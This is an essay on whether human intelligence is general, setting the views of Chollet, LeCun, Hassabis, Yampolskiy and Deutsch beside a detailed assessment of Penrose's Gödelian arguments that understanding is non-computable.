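Carlsen does better on Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skill. The full definition adjusts for what the system starts with, how much experience it gets, and how different new tasks are from those it has already met. DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play only about 110,000. Carlsen also had books, coaches and computers to learn from, so the comparison isn't exact, but he almost certainly learned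 far more from each game than AlphaZero did.

Chollet still thinks that humans are general only "in a limited sense". In passages quoted in *Human ≠ AGI*, he describes a scale from handling variations on one task, to adapting across related tasks, to covering everything in human experience. He calls that last level "generality" and adds a possible higher level, "universality", which would cover any task that could practically be tackled in our universe.

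Some of his examples of human limits are about memory, like multiplying ten-digit numbers. A more interesting one is planning a route through a set of cities. People are much worse at finding the longest route than the shortest. When looking for the longest, they do worse than a simple rule of always going next to the farthest city. The map is the same size in both cases, so a lack of memory can't easily explain the difference, and human intuition does seem to have a built-in preference for short routes. But anyone can learn the simple rule, so people may be much less specialised in what they can do with an explicit method than in what comes naturally to them.

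In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets a stricter standard, calling an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fail this standard because programs can do things that no unaided person can, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a photograph of the back of the eye whether someone smokes. Animals fail too, and each species is general only within its own set of domains.

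This definition is clear, but only a mind with the greatest possible breadth meets it. A mind that could learn everything except one skill that some other agent had would not count as general, so the definition can't be used to describe how minds differ in breadth. Because an AGI in Yampolskiy's sense can learn whatever is learnable, he equates it with superintelligence and concludes that the transition from one to the other must be sudden. But a machine with human breadth isn't an AGI by his definition, so we can't infer from the definition how long it would take to get from that machine to superintelligence, which could still be a week or fifty years.

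### The definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They go through prominent definitions and find a fault in each.

| Definition | Fault | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general |
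| Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do | Inconsistent | Covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Inconsistent | Chollet says himself that human generality is limited |
| OpenAI: better than humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent, and hard to assess | Covers only some tasks, and the list of tests would keep growing |
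| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Finite resources |

OpenAI's definition has two faults because it appears twice in their list, the first time under the name of Morris and colleagues.

The charges of inconsistency are all about the word "general". Hassabis could remove the inconsistency by calling his goal "human-range intelligence" and still aim at the same machine. Goldfeder and colleagues expected this reply, and they answer that the name of a whole field's goal matters because researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating them and neglect useful tasks that no human can do. This is reasonable advice, but it isn't a reason to think that a machine with human range is impossible.

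Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. The definition resembles Chollet's, except that they refuse to call such a system general and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

SAI would be superhuman across the whole range of human tasks, so their critique doesn't deny that superhuman AI is possible. Their goal is in one respect more ambitious than Bostrom's superintelligence, which allows a few exceptions. But they require only that the system be able to learn each task. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the term "artificial superintelligence"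 to AGI because it doesn't assume anything about whether human intelligence is general. He thinks it plainly isn't, because a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

SAI doesn't clearly pass the tests that the other definitions failed. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. The standard in their abstract is lower than the one in their definition, since it covers only the important things that people can do. Measuring the speed of learning still requires deciding how much weight to give each task, since one system may learn tax law faster and another may learn surgery faster.

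### What finite resources rule out

The claim that a definition isn't feasible rests on an argument about energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them.

This would be right if every task needed its own share of resources, but one method can often handle any number of tasks. There are infinitely many multiplication problems, and a child who learns long multiplication doesn't have to divide her effort among them. She still couldn't multiply numbers with a trillion digits, so finite resources do limit which problems she can solve with the method.

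Overlap between subjects helps too. Suppose ten subjects take 100 hours each to learn, and 60 of those hours cover the same reading and mathematics in every subject. Someone who learns the common part once needs 60 hours for that and 40 for each subject, or 460 hours instead of 1,000. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that learning several tasks can also hurt performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity in a network. How much a system gains or loses from breadth therefore depends on the tasks.

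Their argument does support the narrower conclusion that, with fixed resources, a system devoted entirely to protein folding will probably do better at it than one that also learns to fold laundry. But a generalist with enough resources could lose to a different specialist program in every domain and still be better than every human in all of them.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with their own proposal. A reader quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says humans can learn anything but not everything. A person who needs 10,000 hours to master a profession would need ten million hours for a thousand professions, and an 80-year life has only about 700,000. Software can get around this limit because people can copy it. If an SAI learned as quickly as a person, a thousand copies could each learn a different profession in 10,000 hours, or about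 14 months of continuous work. With a program to send each job to the right copy, the copies together would perform a wide range of tasks at human level or above. Morris and colleagues require this of AGI, so if SAI is feasible, their AGI should be too.

### The argument from Turing completeness

Hassabis's claim that brains can learn anything computable relies on Turing's work from 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Turing showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. A system is Turing-complete if it could do the same with unlimited memory.

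*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives two reasons to think that human minds count as general. Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and people learn to use systems that are provably universal, such as programming languages. One of the simplest of these systems is Rule 110, which a patient child could follow. It is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

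But if a row of coloured cells is universal, universality can't be what makes a mind generally intelligent. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) make this point more strongly in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They took a system of 1,857 simple rules that can imitate a universal Turing machine and found a prompt that made one of Meta's Llama 4 models carry out every rule correctly. They then did the same with untrained language models that had random settings. For these they had to train a codebook that translates the rules' symbols into inputs for the model and its outputs back into symbols, so a sceptic might argue that the result is partly due to the codebook. They conclude that training doesn't make a model universal, only easier to program. An untrained model is therefore as universal as a brain, even though it can't answer a simple question.

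Being able to run any program is also different from being able to learn any program. For any learner that a computer could run, there is a computable sequence of zeros and ones whose every digit the learner predicts wrongly, however much time, memory and data it has. A program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the learner and always outputting the opposite of its prediction. Since Hassabis regards brains as approximate Turing machines, his claim can't be literally true of them either. But the sequence is designed only to defeat one particular learner, and someone given the program could easily continue it. His claim is more plausible if "learning" includes being taught and nobody has designed the task to defeat the learner.

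Goldfeder and colleagues' reply about finite memory and time is therefore a good one, but people can stretch their limits. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so an idea that needs six is out of reach. If the mind names a group of three symbols, the name takes up only one place. Two such names then express an idea made of six symbols. With groups of five, a second level of names covers 25 symbols and a third covers 125. Students do something similar when they learn what a derivative is and then use the word without repeating the definition. The mind still has to remember what each name stands for, so its reach is greater but not infinite.

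### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim than Hassabis. He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he rejects the worry that AGIs might think on a level as far above humans as humans are above insects. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can do what any other can, so human brains can think anything an AGI can. The only limits are speed and memory, which he says technology can remove.

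Deutsch thinks an explainer needs more than computing power. It has to create and criticise new ideas, and be free to change its goals. He argues that chess programs improved because their designers confined them more and more narrowly to promising moves, whereas an AGI could refuse to play, or abandon a winning line for a more interesting one. So he doesn't consider the program that beats Carlsen even a step toward generality.

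The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong discussion, quotes Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the brain's limit is speed or memory, people can use computers, as they already use pencil and paper. If the limit is anything else, he thinks Rees is saying that the world can't be explained, which amounts to believing in the supernatural.

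The second half of this answer needs more support. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch's argument requires a threshold that humans have crossed and chimpanzees haven't, with no further threshold above it. He argues that any special hardware another mind had for some kind of thought would be a computer, so people could add an equivalent to their own brains. But if a person needs that addition to grasp an idea, they couldn't have grasped it with their original brain.

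Readers in the discussion make a related objection about pencils and computers. One says that in kindergarten he could have learned every symbol manipulation needed for Boolean logic, the rules computers use for combining true and false. He could then have carried out any computation, but with no idea why he was doing it. A person could likewise follow every step of a superhuman proof without understanding it. Another reader defends Deutsch by saying that people don't need infinite memory because they can always make more. That answers the objection about storage, but a person can store an idea in a notebook without understanding it.

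In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could all explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to learn. Deutsch's claim seems hard to disprove, because any failure can be put down to a lack of interest or the wrong background. Patel also doubted that anyone could easily increase a brain's speed and memory.

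Even if Deutsch is right, machines could surpass people in the sense Bostrom meant. Aaronson's simulated Einstein can have only thoughts that the real Einstein could have had, but it thinks a thousand times faster. Technology might eventually let people keep up, but a machine could be far ahead until that technology was developed.

### Disagreements of substance and of wording

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) sorts researchers by what they assume about intelligence. Realists think it is a single capacity that systems have in different degrees, so systems can be ranked. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a way of life, with no common measure. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, which works in open desert but would fail in a forest.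 A realist sees the ant and a human hiker as solving the same navigation problem, while a pluralist sees two different problems. The paper allows for positions in between.

The labels "pluralist" and "realist" fit LeCun and Deutsch badly. LeCun calls human intelligence specialised, as a pluralist would, but he freely compares Carlsen's intelligence with a program's, which a strict pluralist would call a mistake. SAI also ranks all systems by one quantity, the speed of learning. Calling humans specialised therefore doesn't commit LeCun to the view that minds can't be compared. Deutsch sounds like a realist because he thinks every thinking being creates knowledge in fundamentally the same way, but he doubts that any fixed test could measure this ability.

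| | Are humans general? | Can machines surpass them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Yes, in principle | Expects at least AGI, possibly within five years |
| LeCun | No | Yes, eventually in every domain |
| Chollet | Within the range of human experience | Yes, in efficiency or breadth |
| Yampolskiy | No, because other agents can learn things humans can't | Yes, and by a wide margin |
| Deutsch | Yes, as universal explainers | In speed and memory, until technology closes the gap |

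Hassabis and LeCun mostly disagree about what to call the range of human abilities. Both accept that brains have limited memory, that no finite system is best at everything, and that people have learned many things their ancestors never did. They wouldn't disagree about LeCun's example of a child with a scrambled optic nerve, because Hassabis could accept that she would never see well and attribute this to her limited time and memory.

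LeCun and Hassabis do disagree about how and how soon machines will match people. LeCun thinks that language models aren't enough and that the field needs several conceptual breakthroughs. Hassabis is more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he said at Google's I/O conference in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years. They can settle this disagreement with evidence about AI systems, but not by defining "general".

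Deutsch and Yampolskiy also have a real disagreement about whether there are ideas that no human could ever understand, even with help. Deutsch's position depends on the premise that all thinking is computation, which Penrose denies.

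## Penrose's argument that understanding cannot be computed

Penrose denies that all thinking is computation. From a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, he concludes that mathematicians judge what is true in a way no computer program could reproduce, and that they need consciousness to do so. He made a different argument for this in each of two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the arguments reject both. They accept that if human mathematical reasoning follows a sound program, humans can't prove that the program is sound. The first argument requires this to be absurd, but they don't think it is. They think the second argument relies on assumptions that contradict each other.

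Penrose's claim goes further than the philosopher John Searle's. Searle allows that a computer could simulate everything a brain does, but denies that the simulation would understand anything. In a summary of his first book for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Penrose (1990) argues that a computer couldn't even simulate a conscious person's outward behaviour properly. He thinks brains obey precise physical laws, but that some of these laws are non-computable, meaning no program can work out their consequences.

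### Formal systems and Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The standard example, Peano arithmetic, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proof by induction. Given unlimited time, a computer can print every theorem of such a system. Conversely, the mathematical statements that any program prints can be used as the axioms of a formal system. So a limit on formal systems is also a limit on programs.

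A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995), Solomon Feferman gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but adding it never leads to a contradiction.

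For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that is true exactly when F doesn't prove it. Logicians call this statement the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F). Suppose F is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If F proved G(F), then G(F) would be true. But G(F) is true only if F doesn't prove it, which is a contradiction. So a sound system can't prove its own Gödel sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

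Penrose uses Turing's version of Gödel's theorem, which is about computer programs. Suppose we have a list of all programs that take one number as input, and a program A that checks whether they run forever. Given two numbers q and n, A stops only if program q never stops on input n. If we always give A the same number twice, it becomes a program with one input, so it is somewhere on the list, say at number k. Running program k on input k is then the same computation as running A on k and k. If that computation stopped, it would follow that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So it runs forever. We can prove this, but A can't show it, because A shows that a program runs forever only by stopping.

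Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for any statement that a particular computation never stops. Fermat's Last Theorem is one, because it is equivalent to the statement that a search for a counterexample never stops. A consistent system is sound for P-sentences, meaning that every P-sentence it proves is true. If it proved that a program never stops when the program does stop, it could also prove the opposite by tracing the run to its end, so it would be inconsistent.

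Gödel also showed that F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but can't prove that F is consistent. So to know that G(F) is true, which F can't prove, a person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the consistency of other systems can be extremely hard to determine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. That system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was.

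### The first argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see the truth of any machine's Gödel sentence, so no person is equivalent to a machine. Penrose noticed a gap in this argument. A mathematician who was a machine might not know which machine, and then couldn't work out the Gödel sentence or have any reason to trust it. He tried to close the gap as follows:

1. Suppose mathematicians judge what is true by following an algorithm, which is equivalent to a formal system.
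2. Different mathematicians might follow different algorithms. But a correct proof that convinces one will convince any other who grasps it, so in effect they all share one system, F.
3. If they knew what F was and trusted it, they would see that G(F) is true.
4. F can't prove G(F), so F would not be the system they use after all.
5. So F must be so complicated or obscure that mathematicians can never know it to be valid.
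6. But mathematicians don't accept results on the authority of rules they can't understand. They reduce each proof to simple and obvious steps, so step 5 is absurd.
7. Mathematicians therefore don't judge truth merely by following an algorithm.

Penrose calls this about as clear a reduction to absurdity as anyone could hope for, short of a mathematical proof. He focuses on mathematics because the argument can be made most precisely there, but he thinks all conscious thinking has the same non-computable element.

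Gödel had reached step 5 in a 1951 lecture, and stopped there. He said that a program might exist that produces exactly the mathematics humans can know, but that humans could never be mathematically certain that all its output was correct. The program's Gödel sentence would then be a truth that no human could prove. Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems in arithmetic that humans can never solve. He believed the first, but didn't think he had proved it.

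Koellner asked whether a cleverer argument from the same assumptions could do better. To be generous to Penrose, he considered an ideal human mind that proves only truths, draws every logical conclusion from what it knows, and, whenever it knows something, knows that it knows it. This mind knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. The table shows which claims about this mind are compatible with the assumptions, according to results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson.

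| Claim | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the mathematics that the ideal mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mind knows that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| The ideal mind knows of one particular machine that it does this | No (Reinhardt) |

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. A mind could know that it was a machine without knowing which machine, just as a detective can know that one of the guests is the thief without knowing which one. Gödel's theorem rules out only its knowing which machine it is. Koellner concludes that these assumptions are not enough to prove that the mind isn't a machine. Penrose's argument therefore depends on whether step 5 is absurd.

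### Whether mathematicians could be using a method they can't understand

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, David Chalmers (1995) thinks it would be unsurprising if the rules behind human reasoning were too complicated for us to verify. He points out that the program that produces this reasoning might be something like a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can always convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program itself. A mathematician could be sure of every line of a proof and still be unable to check that the brain processes she uses to recognise good proofs are always reliable.

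She also couldn't discover the program by introspection. Neuroscientists might discover it by studying her brain and then tell her, but Chalmers argues that this wouldn't lead to a contradiction either. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove with its own resources, and she would have learned about F from outside.

Chalmers also suggests where the hidden limit might be. Someone who trusts F can add G(F) as an axiom. The stronger system has a new Gödel sentence, which they can add too, and so on. After infinitely many additions, they can collect everything into one system and start again. Feferman agrees with Penrose that no single algorithm can be laid down in advance to organise all these stages. If people were machines, they would eventually reach a stage too complicated for them to recognise as sound. Everyday mathematics is far from that stage, so its steps could all be as clear as Penrose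 says.

Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of his second book, accepted that an unknowable algorithm was logically possible but thought it very implausible. He argued that it would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, and that such questions made no difference to whether our ancestors survived. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general quality of understanding. But a general ability to reason might be computable, and people could have applied it to set theory long after it evolved for other purposes, as Pinker suggests they did with abstract problems in general. So the fact that our ancestors had no use for set theory doesn't favour either explanation.

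In his other reply, Penrose agreed that the program inside a robot mathematician might be too complicated for anyone to understand, but he said engineers would know the procedures that produced it, such as training neural networks or simulating evolution. He argued that one could use these procedures to construct a formal system covering everything such robots would ever firmly assert, and that the robots could then apply Gödel's theorem to it. He complained that several critics, including the philosopher Tim Maudlin, had missed this point.

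But knowing how a robot was made is different from knowing that it is always right. An engineer can know every detail of a network's training and still be unable to guarantee that its next answer will be right. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, similarly argued that a robot might become a good mathematician only by growing up among teachers and colleagues, so the system might have to simulate billions of copies of the universe and wait for mathematicians to appear. Nobody would have any reason to believe that such a system was sound.

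Penrose reports that Maudlin also doubted whether the argument had any implications for observable behaviour. Everything a person says and writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce it, if only from a stored list. Penrose replied that the same reasoning would stop scientists from inferring any law of physics from observations, because those are finite too. He added that a list covering every possible question and follow-up would need exponentially more storage than a person has, and that whoever wrote it would have to understand the questions to get the answers right. His first point is fair, since scientists regularly prefer a good theory to a list of data. But it supports his conclusion only if there is already good reason to think that no efficient program could produce the behaviour, and a program can be far more compact than a list.

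### Human error

Even if mathematicians could know their own algorithm, Penrose's argument would work only if that algorithm was sound. Turing noted in 1947 that results like Gödel's don't limit machines that sometimes make mistakes, and that nobody should expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent.

McDermott used the history of the four-colour theorem to make the same case. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof in 1879, and nobody exposed the mistake until 1890. McDermott saw no reason to think mathematicians were free of such errors at any other time.

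Penrose had tried to avoid this problem by considering only "unassailable" conclusions, which a mathematician would never have to withdraw. McDermott couldn't find anything in mathematical practice that matched this description. Journals publish errors, and some have gone unnoticed for more than a century. McDermott also warned against confusing the rules a computer follows with the statements it prints. A program that answers every claim with "that is true and also false" follows its rules perfectly, although its answers are contradictory. So if someone showed him the program that ran his brain, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct.

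Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he was concerned with what they could understand in principle. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem supplied an important idea for the successful proof of 1976. Penrose argued that if human mathematics were fundamentally unsound, most of science would be in doubt too. He also asked how mathematicians, if they were only computers, could recognise a non-computable standard of truth and correct their work to match it.

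But a computer can do something like this. Suppose a machine begins by asserting that every program runs forever. It then runs all of them, a few steps at a time, and withdraws its assertion about any program that stops. It makes many mistakes, but it eventually corrects them all and never withdraws a true assertion. In the long run its assertions match the truth about all P-sentences, which no error-free program could achieve. However, the procedure never shows which of the remaining assertions are final. Penrose could fairly say that a proof gives mathematicians a certainty that this machine lacks. Still, the example shows that approaching a non-computable standard by correcting errors doesn't require non-computable powers.

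*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends Gödel's theorem to systems that can withdraw statements but eventually settle down. If human mathematical knowledge settles down in this way and ends up with no false claims that some search will succeed, then either the brain does something no computer can, or there is a true statement of arithmetic that humans can never prove. These are the same two alternatives Gödel left open in 1951, so allowing for correctable errors doesn't decide between them.

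Chalmers thought Penrose's argument must have a deeper problem than human error. He found it plausible that people have a sound underlying ability, even if they sometimes make mistakes. If error were the only problem, he reasoned, no sound program could match everything people can do in arithmetic, and our mistakes would somehow be essential to our insight.

### The second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a new argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect a complicated program and see that it is sound. Penrose complained in 1996 that nearly all his critics had overlooked it, and Chalmers, the exception, thought it much more interesting than the first. In the version that Penrose gave in his reply, a mathematician is shown a formal system F and considers whether F covers every method of proof available to humans. Penrose abbreviates this possibility as "I am F". She reasons as follows:

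1. Suppose I am F.
2. Then F is sound, because genuine methods of proof establish only truths.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". F′ is also sound, because adding a true assumption to a sound system can't lead to false conclusions.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. I have now shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F covers all my methods, so F can show this too.
6. F′ includes the assumption that I am F, so F′ can prove G(F′). This contradicts step 4.
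7. So I am not F, and the same reasoning works for any other formal system.

Chalmers thought the argument showed at most that she couldn't *know* that she was F. Even that would be a problem for AI, because scientists could never discover which program a human mind was. Penrose insisted that the argument works if we merely suppose that she is F, and so proves that she isn't.

Feferman also listed technical mistakes that the book made about Gödel's theorem. The most important was that Penrose treated the claim that a system is omega-consistent, a stronger condition than consistency, as a P-sentence, when it has a more complicated logical form. He also used "sound" in two senses, sometimes applying it only to P-sentences and sometimes to all of arithmetic. Penrose accepted these corrections and used the ordinary Gödel sentence in later printings. Both men agreed that the mistakes didn't by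 themselves undermine Penrose's case.

Feferman was unconvinced for other reasons, although he too found it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer. He wrote that mathematicians find proofs through insight and trial and error, not by searching mechanically through every possible proof. But he thought Gödel's theorem added nothing to this observation. He also questioned whether people have to understand what a system is about in order to know that it is consistent. Logicians can sometimes show that one system is consistent if another, more trusted one is.

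### Whether a mind can be certain that it is sound

Chalmers thought the deepest flaw was in step 2, where the mathematician assumes that her own methods are sound. He gave a proof, which he credited to Daryl McCullough, that any mind certain of its own consistency will contradict itself, given a few modest assumptions about what it knows of its own beliefs.

Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence S that is true exactly when the mind doesn't believe S. The mind can reason that if it believed S, it would know that it did, and would therefore also believe that S was false. That would make it inconsistent. But it is certain that it is consistent, so it concludes that it doesn't believe S, which means that S is true. Now it believes S, so it has contradicted itself.

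This proof never assumes that the mind is a computer, so a mind with non-computable powers would have the same problem. If some of an argument's assumptions already contradict each other, a contradiction derived from all of them isn't evidence against the others. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had rejected the wrong assumption, and that human reasoning may be sound but humans can't be unassailably certain that it is.

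Penrose answered that a mind can trust itself as long as it limits the kinds of statement it makes. He imagined a mind that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else, which no computer could do. This mind can privately believe that all its assertions are true without contradicting itself. The sentence "this mind never asserts this sentence" isn't a P-sentence for it, so it never has to assert or deny that sentence. For a computer, the corresponding sentence is that a certain program never prints something, which is a P-sentence. Penrose concluded that with this restriction the contradiction affects only computers.

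This is a good answer to Chalmers's proof, but it seems to undermine the argument it was meant to save. Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs that argument and finds that it needs two principles. The first is that whatever humans can prove is true, and the second is that any statement that has been proved is humanly provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that, if these principles apply to every sentence, together they lead to a contradiction in any theory with basic arithmetic. Stewart Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, Truth, and Penrose's New Argument*, had also noticed that Penrose's principles were inconsistent.

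The natural remedy, which Penrose himself proposes, is to apply the principles only to statements of arithmetic. Stern points out that steps 3 and 5 in the list above then fail. "I am F" is a claim about what humans can prove, so neither it nor "if I am F, then G(F′) is true" is a statement of arithmetic. If F covers only P-sentences, nothing guarantees that it can show what the mathematician showed in step 5. If F also covers her private reasoning, the paradox returns.

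### Formal work on the second argument

Gödel had hoped that a proper solution to paradoxes of this kind would lead to a proof that the mind isn't a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested this hope with a system called DTK, which has rules for both truth and human provability. Corradini and Galvan (2024) explain in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* that DTK avoids paradox by treating some sentences, such as "This sentence is false", as indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. Statements of arithmetic are always determinate. The rule for counting a proved sentence as humanly knowable applies only to determinate sentences.

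In DTK, Koellner proved Gödel's conclusion that either the mind surpasses every machine or some truths are beyond human proof. But Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, and the system can't prove or refute either alternative. Koellner found the same when he strengthened the principles about human provability, and he gives reasons to expect it with other plausible theories of truth.

Stern found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but he didn't think this made the conclusion any more believable, because the proof depended on a pathological feature of the theory.

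Koellner rejected two steps of Penrose's argument because they applied DTK's rules to indeterminate sentences. Corradini and Galvan are more sympathetic to Penrose. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), they replied that both steps become legitimate if the sentences are read as being only about arithmetic, but they accepted that the argument was still partly inconclusive.

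In a 2024 paper, Corradini and Galvan proved that mind and machine must differ in some way. If a machine matches the ideal human mind on all of arithmetic, there is at least one statement outside pure mathematics that the mind can know and the machine can't derive. But this doesn't make the mind better at mathematics. They stress that a machine might prove arithmetical statements that humans could never know, in which case humans couldn't know that the machine was consistent. Their result is much weaker than what Penrose wanted, since it leaves open whether machines could equal or surpass people in all of arithmetic.

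### The physics Penrose proposes

If the brain does something that no computer can, some physical process must be non-computable. Ordinary quantum effects don't help, because a quantum computer can't compute anything that a conventional computer couldn't eventually compute. Penrose therefore looks to physics that nobody has worked out yet. A quantum object can be in a superposition of two states, such as two positions, but anyone who measures it finds only one. He proposes that a superposition collapses by itself after roughly ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational difference between the two states, and that no algorithm determines the result. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed this into orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, which holds that such collapses in microtubules, protein tubes inside nerve cells, produce moments of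 consciousness. Few physicists or neuroscientists accept this speculative theory. Penrose himself noted in 1990 that the brain seems too hot to preserve delicate quantum states for long. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that they would last less than a trillionth of a second, though supporters of Orch OR calculate much longer times. A 2020 experiment didn't find the radiation that the simplest models of gravitational collapse predict, which counts against those models but not necessarily against Penrose's own. Nobody has shown that collapse is non-computable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that some critics doubt whether the argument from Gödel would support these claims about physics and consciousness. Chalmers argues that it is no easier to see why a quantum process in microtubules should give rise to conscious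 experience than why a computation should.

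## Whether Penrose's argument makes intelligence domain-bound

Penrose argues that computers lack understanding, which he treats as a general quality of conscious minds, as useful for building traps as for proving theorems. The limit he describes separates conscious minds from computers in every domain, and he doesn't argue that all intelligence is domain-bound. But he also predicted that computers would be unable to do certain things, and several of those predictions now look wrong.

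### Understanding as a general quality

Penrose is plainest on this point in his 1996 reply to his critics, where he suggests that natural selection favoured a "non-specific non-computational quality" such as understanding, rather than a specialised algorithm for mathematics. In 1990 he had given examples of its uses, such as designing mammoth traps or, in apes, seeing the value of a tool. On his account, logicians use the same ability for proofs. This claim that one ability transfers across domains puts him close to the psychologists who think people rely on general abilities in every domain.

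Penrose extends the claim beyond mathematics and beyond humans. In 1990 he wrote that any conscious thinking, including that of some animals, "would, at root, have to be the same phenomenon". He named dolphins, chimpanzees and dogs among the candidates for conscious animals. He thinks a dog's mind and a logician's share the most important ingredient, whereas someone who believed in massive modularity would expect them to consist largely of different mechanisms for different problems.

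In his later talks and remarks, Penrose still doesn't claim that intelligence is confined to particular domains. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in May 2018, he said that evolution could easily have selected a general understanding, which people can then apply in different areas (captions to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote*, 2018). Three days earlier, he had debated the philosopher Emanuele Severino in Milan. The introduction to the published debate, in Penrose, Severino and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (2022), summarises his view as being that intelligence implies understanding and understanding implies awareness. In more recent remarks, reported in Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"*, he says that AI isn't conscious and so shouldn't count as intelligent.

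In his 1996 reply, Penrose says that belief systems which trust themselves must be "restricted as to what kind of assertion they are competent to address". This is how he avoids the paradox about minds that are certain of their own soundness. The kinds are logical forms, not areas of knowledge. One is the P-sentence, which says that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a P-sentence because it says that a search for an exception would never end. The claim that a program for controlling lifts never halts is also a P-sentence. The twin prime conjecture, that there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by two, doesn't have this form, because no single search could refute it. The restriction therefore puts Goldbach's conjecture in the same class as the claim about the lift program, and in a different class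 from the twin prime conjecture, even though both conjectures are about primes. It also limits only what the mind officially asserts, not what it can think about.

### "Artificial cleverness"

In Geneva, Penrose said he had never liked the term "artificial intelligence", because it suggests that the machine understands something. He proposed "artificial cleverness" instead. This is partly a dispute about words, since a machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without any awareness.

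Penrose compared AI to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. A learner driver has to think about each action, but with practice the cerebellum takes over. It also lets a concert pianist play fast and accurately without thinking about each finger. Penrose expects AI to match this kind of skill, which resembles the secondary modules that Burkart and colleagues describe. In his account, specialised skills exist because a general, conscious mind worked them out first.

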